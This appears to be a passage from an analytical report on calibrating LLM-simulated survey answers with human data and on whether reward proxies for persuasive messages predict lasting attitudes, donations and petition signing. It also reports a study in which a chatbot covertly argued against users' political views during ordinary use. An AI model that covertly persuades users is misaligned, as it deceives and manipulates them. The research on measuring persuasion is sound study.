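The main calibration method is *prediction-powered inference*. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain it for a single average. Let Y be a person's real answer and S the simulated answer for the same person, based on that person's profile. Researchers simulate N people, collect real answers from a much smaller sample of n people from the same population, and simulate those n people as well. The estimate is

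average of S over the N simulated people + average of (Y − S) over the n real people.

Suppose 10,000 simulated people rate their support for a carbon tax at 62 on average. A sample of 200 real people averages 55, while the simulated answers for those same 200 average 61. The simulation is 6 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56.

The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the simulation is, because a simulation that is 6 points too high raises the first term by 6 and lowers the second by 6. The estimate differs from the plain human average of 55 because the simulated answers for the 200 participants averaged one point lower than those for the larger group. That suggests the sample happened to include slightly too many opponents of the tax.

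If the two groups are separate random samples, the variance of the estimate is

Var(S)/N + Var(Y − S)/n.

Simulated answers are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term shrinks only with more human answers or a better simulation. If Y and S both have a standard deviation of 25 and their correlation is ρ, then Var(Y − S) = 2 × 25² × (1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.3, this variance is 875, compared with 625 for the human answers alone, so the correction would make the estimate less precise.

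The remedy is to give the simulation a weight λ:

average of Y + λ × (average of S over the N people − average of S over the n people).

The original method sets λ to 1. The manual for a software package, van Loon and Kanopka (2026), *Causal Inference in Experiments with Mixed-Subjects Designs*, gives the weight that minimizes the variance. When N is very large, it is λ = ρ × SD(Y)/SD(S), and the variance becomes

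Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²)/n.

The n human answers are then as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) human answers would be without the simulation. The last column below applies this to the earlier problem of detecting a 2-point gap between two messages, which took 2,450 people per message.

| Correlation between simulated and human answers | Gain in effective sample size | People needed per message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 2,230 |
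| 0.5 | 33% | 1,840 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 1,250 |

These are best cases. With 200 real and 2,000 simulated people, for example, the gain at ρ = 0.7 is 80%.

### Comparing two messages

Van Loon and Kanopka extend the method to experiments. A simulated person can answer after reading message A and again after reading message B, while each real participant reads only one. The estimated advantage of A is

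average of (S_A − S_B) over the simulated people
+ average of (Y − S_A) over participants who read A
− average of (Y − S_B) over participants who read B.

Suppose message A scores 3 points higher than message B in the simulation. Participants who read A answer 4 points below their simulated counterparts, and participants who read B answer 2 points below theirs. The corrected estimate of A's advantage is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 point. Researchers can also use a separate weight for each message in case the simulation is more accurate for one of them.

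The user guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, assumes a price of $5 per human answer and 1 cent per simulated one. A $5,000 budget then pays for either 1,000 people or a mixture of 956 people and 10,000 simulated ones who answer for both messages. The mixture is equivalent to about 1,050 people at ρ = 0.3 and about 1,870 at ρ = 0.7. Below ρ = 0.21, the developer would do better spending the whole budget on people.

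The correlation in these formulas is between the answers of individuals who read the same message, whereas the correlations of 0.85 and 0.61 reported for GPT-4 compared average effects across interventions. A simulator's ability to predict which message is better contributes nothing to the corrected estimate, because adding 3 points to every simulated answer for message A raises the first line of the formula by 3 and lowers the second line by 3. Only the simulator's ability to predict differences between people makes the estimate more precise.

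An earlier answer from the same participant usually does that job better. If earlier and final answers have a correlation of 0.8, each participant counts as 2.8 participants, since the same factor of 1 − r² applies. Adding a simulation helps only if it predicts differences in the final answers that the earlier answers don't. Suppose a simulation's answers have a correlation of 0.7 with people's final answers, but only because it was given their earlier answers and stays close to them, with a correlation of 0.85. Once the analysis uses the earlier answers directly, the simulation adds less than 1% to the effective sample size.

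### Gains in real datasets

Gains so far have been small. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed treating human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra information. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that they added 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. That gain of about 13% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 under the formulas above.

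*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, with 100 human answers to each. Averages from simulated answers alone were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting them with a weight of 1 removed most of this error but reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43%. Tuned weights increased the effective sample size by 1% to 7% on average, and by 14% at most. These weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the best estimates made little use of the simulation.

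Wei and Zhu studied 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, with profiles drawn from census data on more than 3 million people. Conventional statistical models trained on survey answers gave average gains of 7% to 12%, while the best language models gave less than 3%. Gains were smaller for opinions than for health, and usually smaller for differences between groups than for averages.

Language models were more competitive where survey data were scarce. GPT-5-mini's predictions of people's self-rated health correlated at 0.44 with their answers, about as well as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 answers. A developer working on a policy that no survey has covered would be similarly short of data, although opinions may be harder to predict than health.

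*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) measures how many human respondents a simulation is worth when there are no human answers to the new question. The method uses older questions with known human results and builds a confidence interval around the average simulated answer to each. Adding simulated answers narrows the intervals, and eventually they miss the human average too often. The largest number of simulated answers that avoids this, after an adjustment for the extra width given to the intervals, is the number of people the model is worth.

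GPT-4o did best on 385 opinion questions, where its simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people. On school mathematics questions, all eight models were equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an average of 58 answers has a standard error of 3.3 points, which is too large to help much in detecting 2-point differences. However, this study did not test treatment effects, and some of the simulation's error may cancel when one message is compared with another.

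Ignoring the limit leads to great overconfidence. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) treated GPT-3.5's simulated ratings for a US election survey as real answers, and the resulting confidence intervals contained the true average in only 3% of cases.

### Choosing a simulator after seeing the results

Researchers who build a simulation choose a model, a prompt, profile details and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. If they try many combinations and report the one that best matches human answers, the match may be partly luck.

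Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested 252 ways of simulating the same 85 people. These combined nine models at several settings with three levels of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions. The goal was to reproduce the real participants' correlation of 0.26 between belief in a just world and a preference between White and Black Americans. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With GPT-3.5 and one style of prompt, raising only the temperature from 1 to 1.5 moved the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18.

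Cummins then split the participants in half and picked the combination that came closest on the first half. Its error rose from 0.003 on that half to 0.381 on the second. Much of this increase reflects the small sample, because the human correlation itself typically differed by 0.24 between random halves. In a second study, with 66 combinations and 500 people, agreement with human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The winning combination there scored nearly as well on the second half (0.80) as on the first (0.88). Selecting a simulator can therefore work, but it requires a large enough human sample and a separate one to check the choice.

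A developer choosing a reward proxy faces the same risk. Suppose 252 simulators rank messages no better than chance, and the developer compares each with human results for 30 messages. If their errors are independent, the best simulator will show a correlation of about 0.5 by luck. That is as high as GPT-4's uncorrected 0.47 in survey megastudies.

If the human answers used for the correction played no part in choosing the simulator, a bad choice makes the corrected estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Reusing the same answers for both purposes can bias the estimate, so the budget has to cover two separate samples. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between training the simulator and correcting its output. The error was lowest when they used 20% for training. Using 80% for training gave the largest gain in effective sample size, but that gain was very uncertain and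 the estimates were less accurate.

### An average correction and a selected message

A correction that works for an average can fail for the message a proxy ranks first. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 messages with a proxy, tests 50 random ones on people and finds that the scores are 3 points too high on average. Subtracting 3 from every score gives a good estimate of the average effect of all 1,000 messages. But it leaves their order unchanged, so the developer would still pick the same message.

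The top-scoring message is also likely to be overrated more than the average one. As noted earlier, only half of a message's advantage in score is real if random errors vary as much as true effects do. If both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 1,000 scores will be about 9.2 points above average. About 4.6 of those points will be error, even if errors average zero across all messages.

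Studying how the error changes with the score would help, but a random sample of 50 messages will often include none from the top 1%, where overoptimization can make the errors much worse. So the developer has to test the high-scoring messages on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls this approach "simulate-then-validate" and warns that the simulated ranking is less informative than it looks.

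Luck also affects the human test. In the earlier example, a developer tests the ten highest-scoring messages on people and keeps the winner. The winner's measured advantage over the other finalists will be too high by about 0.2 points on average with 880 people per message, and by about 1.6 points with 100. Testing the winner alone on a new sample would give an unbiased figure.

### Testing, retraining and repeating

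Reinforcement learning keeps changing the messages, so one test at the start isn't enough. A developer could proceed in rounds:

1. Train the model against the proxy for a limited number of steps.
2. Randomly assign new participants to read outputs from the new version or from the last version that passed a test.
3. Keep the new version only if it changes attitudes more.
4. Add the results to the proxy's training data, retrain it and start the next round.

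In step 2, every participant can read a different output. Differences between outputs, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, add almost nothing to individual noise of 15 points. Comparing two versions of a model therefore takes about as many people as comparing two messages, or 880 per version when the analysis uses earlier answers. Prediction-powered inference is well suited to estimating the average over outputs sampled from each version, which is the goal here. But on the evidence so far, simulated answers would reduce the number of participants by only a few percent.

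At $2.50 per participant, one round of testing costs $4,400 and ten rounds cost $44,000, while scoring 10,000 outputs individually would cost $22 million. A company that can already pay for the conversations used to train a persuasiveness predictor can therefore afford periodic testing.

A cheaper method skips the retraining. The developer trains against the proxy in one run, saves five versions of the model during it, and tests them in a single experiment for $11,000. If people's attitude change peaks at the second version while the proxy's score keeps rising, the developer uses the second version. Meta's researchers chose among saved versions of their ad writer in a similar way, though without an experiment at that stage.

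The main argument against testing in rounds is that the tests detect only fairly large changes. If each round improves persuasion by 1 point instead of 2, a reliable comparison needs about 3,500 people per version, and ten rounds cost $176,000. With smaller samples, the developer would often reject real improvements.

Retraining on the results may also achieve little, because a round with 1,760 participants adds only 3% to a dataset the size of the UK one. The round can still expose a large error. Suppose half of the new version's 880 outputs contain an invented quotation, and the proxy overrates those outputs by 10 points. The difference between outputs with and without invented quotations would have a standard error of about 1 point, so the error would be obvious. An overrating of 1 point would be too small to distinguish from noise, and training could keep exploiting it.

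*This human study did not involve human subjects* questions whether researchers with enough human data to correct a simulation still need the simulation. For a campaign that wants one good message, the proxy is mainly useful for drawing up a shortlist, and the campaign can then test the shortlisted messages on people to choose between them. A chatbot writes a new reply to every user, so its developer can't test the replies on people in advance and needs a proxy to score them. Human tests can only show whether the versions trained on that proxy are still improving.

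## From a survey answer to lasting opinion and action

A developer who tests each new version of a model on people still relies on a proxy. Researchers pay participants to read or chat and ask for their opinion minutes later, whereas a campaign wants people to still agree on election day and to sign, donate or vote. Even a predictor that matched the survey answers perfectly could give high scores to messages that have little effect outside the survey.

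### How much remains after weeks and months

When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first UK experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. David Rand, a senior researcher on both projects, said that about a third of the effect of US conversations about the 2024 presidential candidates remained after a month (*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

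Two other studies followed up on both AI and human persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher. Both the chatbot and the teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots and people, from ordinary survey participants to champion debaters, argued for UK policies. The researchers asked 2,782 of the listeners for their opinions again in September 2026.

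| Persuader | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 0.363 (five-point scale) | 0.206 | 57% |
| Video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 0.349 (five-point scale) | 0.196 | 56% |
| AI chatbots | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The share of the effect that remains depends on the question. The first two rows use an average of three policy questions. On the tuition question alone, the increase in support fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, which is 38% of the original effect.

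If all effects fade by the same proportion, the ranking of messages doesn't change. The table shows no sign that the more persuasive side's effects fade faster. After months, the chatbots were still 1.5 points more persuasive than the human persuaders (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). But these comparisons are between very different persuaders, and the effects of two drafts by one model could fade at different rates. The tests of the UK reward model had no follow-up, so we don't know whether the extra points it gained lasted.

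Lasting effects are also too small to measure routinely as a reward. Detecting a 2-point gap between two messages takes about 880 people per message. If 40% of that gap remains after a month, detecting the remaining 0.8 points takes about 5,500 people per message. If 15% remains, it takes about 39,000, not counting the extra people needed to make up for those who don't return.

The follow-up helps answer one doubt about the survey measure, which is that participants might shift their answers only to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with effects still detectable months later.

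### Persuasion that has to wait for the topic

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for a preregistered eight-week field experiment. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

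Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the policy question, and would be about 0.9 and 9 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The open conversation's effect is close to the average in the UK experiments, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

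Velez and colleagues attribute the gap to exposure, since a survey can assign someone to a political argument but a chatbot can't force its users into one. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. But the comparison does not isolate exposure. Covert arguments may be weaker as well as rarer, and the open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

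A reward based on assigned conversations can't train a model to start conversations or keep people in them. Suppose one opening message leads 20% of recipients into a conversation that moves them by 8 points, and another leads 50% into a conversation that moves them by 5. The first message moves recipients by an average of 1.6 points and the second by 2.5, but a survey that assigns everyone to a conversation would rank the first higher.

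Paying survey participants for their attention may also favor long messages, since a voter who receives one as a text message doesn't have the same reason to read it. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the chatbots' replies averaged 294 words, and the chatbots were 4.1 points more persuasive than debaters who had been coached on how to match them. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a chatbot to about 55 words per reply at human typing speed.

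### Discounting a survey effect for a real campaign

Chen and colleagues based their 2025 framework on the political scientist John Zaller's two steps of persuasion, in which a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate an unskippable YouTube ad's effect in a real campaign as a percentage of its effect in a survey experiment. The median estimate was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%.

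For their cost estimate, Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer. A lasting survey effect of 5 percentage points then becomes 0.05 points. At $50 per 1,000 views, the cost per persuaded voter is

$50 / 1,000 / 0.0005 = $100.

They estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how a campaign recruits people to talk with it, but they assumed that it keeps its full survey effect. If the ad keeps 14% of its survey effect, the experts' median estimate, it costs about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also keeps 14%, its cost rises to between about $340 and $530. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on how much of its survey effect each one keeps.

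A smaller discount for chatbots is reasonable, since someone who replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention, while someone shown a video may look away. A discount of zero is harder to defend, because the transcripts suggested that survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through ads on Meta's platforms.

Few people start these conversations. A Meta ad offering a $1 payment reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, a rate of 0.9%. The rate was similar for a Democratic firm in the 2026 midterm campaign, whose 3 million texts led to just over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If each of those conversations moved someone by 9 points, the average effect per text would be about 0.1 points. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*,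 a commentary in *Nature*, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

At such low response rates, a better opening text can matter more than better arguments. Raising the response rate from 1% to 2% would double a campaign's total effect, while the reward model's largest gain in the UK experiments would increase it by about half.

Newer models have improved at the second step, though this does not make voters more likely to start a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that current models are more persuasive than standard campaign ads. The 2025 experiments had found the two about equal.

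*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the lack of evidence for AI persuasion outside studies to argue that the study results do not carry over. This lack is weak evidence about persuasiveness itself, because campaigns are still experimenting with the technology and an effect of 0.1 points per text would be too small to see in an election result.

### Donations to a charity

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also measured an action by asking participants to choose how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Participants first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, with a chatbot about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour plus prizes for the best performers.

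Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). Claude increased both the share of people who gave and the average amount donors gave. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and found no detectable effect of either kind of conversation on the new donation. A charity would still have the money from the first donation, so persistence matters less here than for an opinion that has to last until an election.

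Chatbots had also beaten canvassers from the same firm in a separate experiment on policy attitudes, by 5.9 points. The two results don't show that the same messages work for both attitudes and donations, because the instructions differed. The chatbots in the attitude experiment were told to provide information about the issue, while Claude, in the donation experiment, was told to explain what an individual donation achieves. The researchers chose those instructions because an earlier study had found that the best strategies for changing attitudes were not the best for prompting action.

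### Signatures on real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. Compared with a neutral conversation, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

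How much a conversation changed attitudes was only weakly related to how much it changed action. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition correlated at 0.05 with the effect on signing it. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for increasing signatures. It raised them by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for asking people to plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the model combine all the strategies.

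The amount people said they had learned also predicted attitude change but not signing (correlations of 0.85 and −0.16 in the second experiment). A reward for attitude change would therefore push a model toward messages full of facts without making people more likely to sign. Selection by the UK reward model favored such messages to some extent.

The correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and from −0.60 to 0.78 for the second, so a moderate positive relationship is possible. Noise in the signing results explains only part of the weak correlation in the second experiment. The reported test of differences between strategies (χ² = 22.4 with 7 degrees of freedom) implies that about 69% of the variation in signing effects was real, so perfect predictions would have had a correlation of about 0.83 with the measured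 effects.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilizing people are different tasks. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. An argument that moves an opponent from 20 to 35 on a 0–100 attitude scale scores well in a survey but probably produces no signature. The same survey could miss the effect of a reminder that prompts supporters to sign without changing their attitudes.

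Advice about money can have a similar effect. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant usually recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations translated into planned and actual spending, but did little to change their uncertainty or their understanding of economic concepts. These conversations would have earned little reward if the reward were based on how much people's understanding of inflation improved.

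### When a correct ranking would be enough

Best-of-n selection depends only on how messages rank, so it picks the same message if all of them keep the same share of their survey effect outside the survey. If that share varies between messages, the ranking can change. For example, a message with a survey effect of 10 points that keeps 10% of it has a real effect of 1 point, while one with a survey effect of 8 points that keeps 14% has a real effect of about 1.1 points. The closer two messages are in the survey, the smaller the difference in shares needed to reverse their ranking.

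The evidence supports the reply better for large contrasts than for small ones. Chatbots beat human persuaders on immediate attitudes, attitudes months later and donations. But the order of strategies changed in the petition experiments, where all the strategies used similar chatbots. That comparison is closer to how a reward would be used.

The best evidence on the other side is O'Keefe's review, in which attitudes and behavior favored the same message in 49 of 60 comparisons. Under the normal-distribution assumptions used earlier, this implies a correlation of about 0.84. Some of the agreement could be due to chance, because if the same people supply both measures, a group that happens to include more enthusiasts will score higher on both. Attitudes may also predict some actions better than others. For example, people who already support a petition may need only a prompt to sign it.

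If a proxy's errors are unrelated to the gap between attitudes and action, its correlation with action is the product of two correlations:

proxy with measured attitude change × measured attitude change with action.

Multiplying GPT-4's corrected figure of 0.61 in survey megastudies by 0.84 gives 0.51, and multiplying the same 0.61 by the 0.18 from the second petition experiment gives 0.11. Even a perfect predictor of survey answers would reach only 0.84 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

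One experiment could show which figure is closer for a particular goal. Researchers would randomly assign people to about 30 messages with that goal, including some that a proxy had scored very highly. They would record each person's attitude immediately and a month later, and whether the person acted. The immediate survey measure would pass if its within-study correlations with later attitude and with action were high after correction for noise, and stayed high among the top-scoring messages.

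About 1,000 people per message would be enough for a useful answer. At that size, if true immediate effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and 40% of each effect remains after a month, about 74% of the variation in the one-month results would reflect real differences between messages. For signing, the share would be about the same as in the second petition experiment. Testing 30 messages would take 30,000 people and cost $75,000 at $2.50 each, plus the follow-up. An observed correlation of 0.7 across the 30 messages would have a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.85, which excludes 0.18.

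A campaign could test messages on people who aren't paid to read them by randomizing which opening text each person receives. Three million texts split evenly among 30 messages would give each message 100,000 recipients, enough to distinguish a signing rate of 0.2% from one of 0.3%. The analysis would have to include everyone who received a text, not just those who replied, because different messages may draw replies from different kinds of people.

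Developers could also train a persuasiveness predictor directly on actions, as advertisers do with clicks. Measuring a message's effect on petition signing as reliably as its effect on attitudes would take about eight times as many people per message. This estimate assumes that true attitude effects again have a standard deviation of 2 points and that signing effects vary as much as they did in the second petition experiment.
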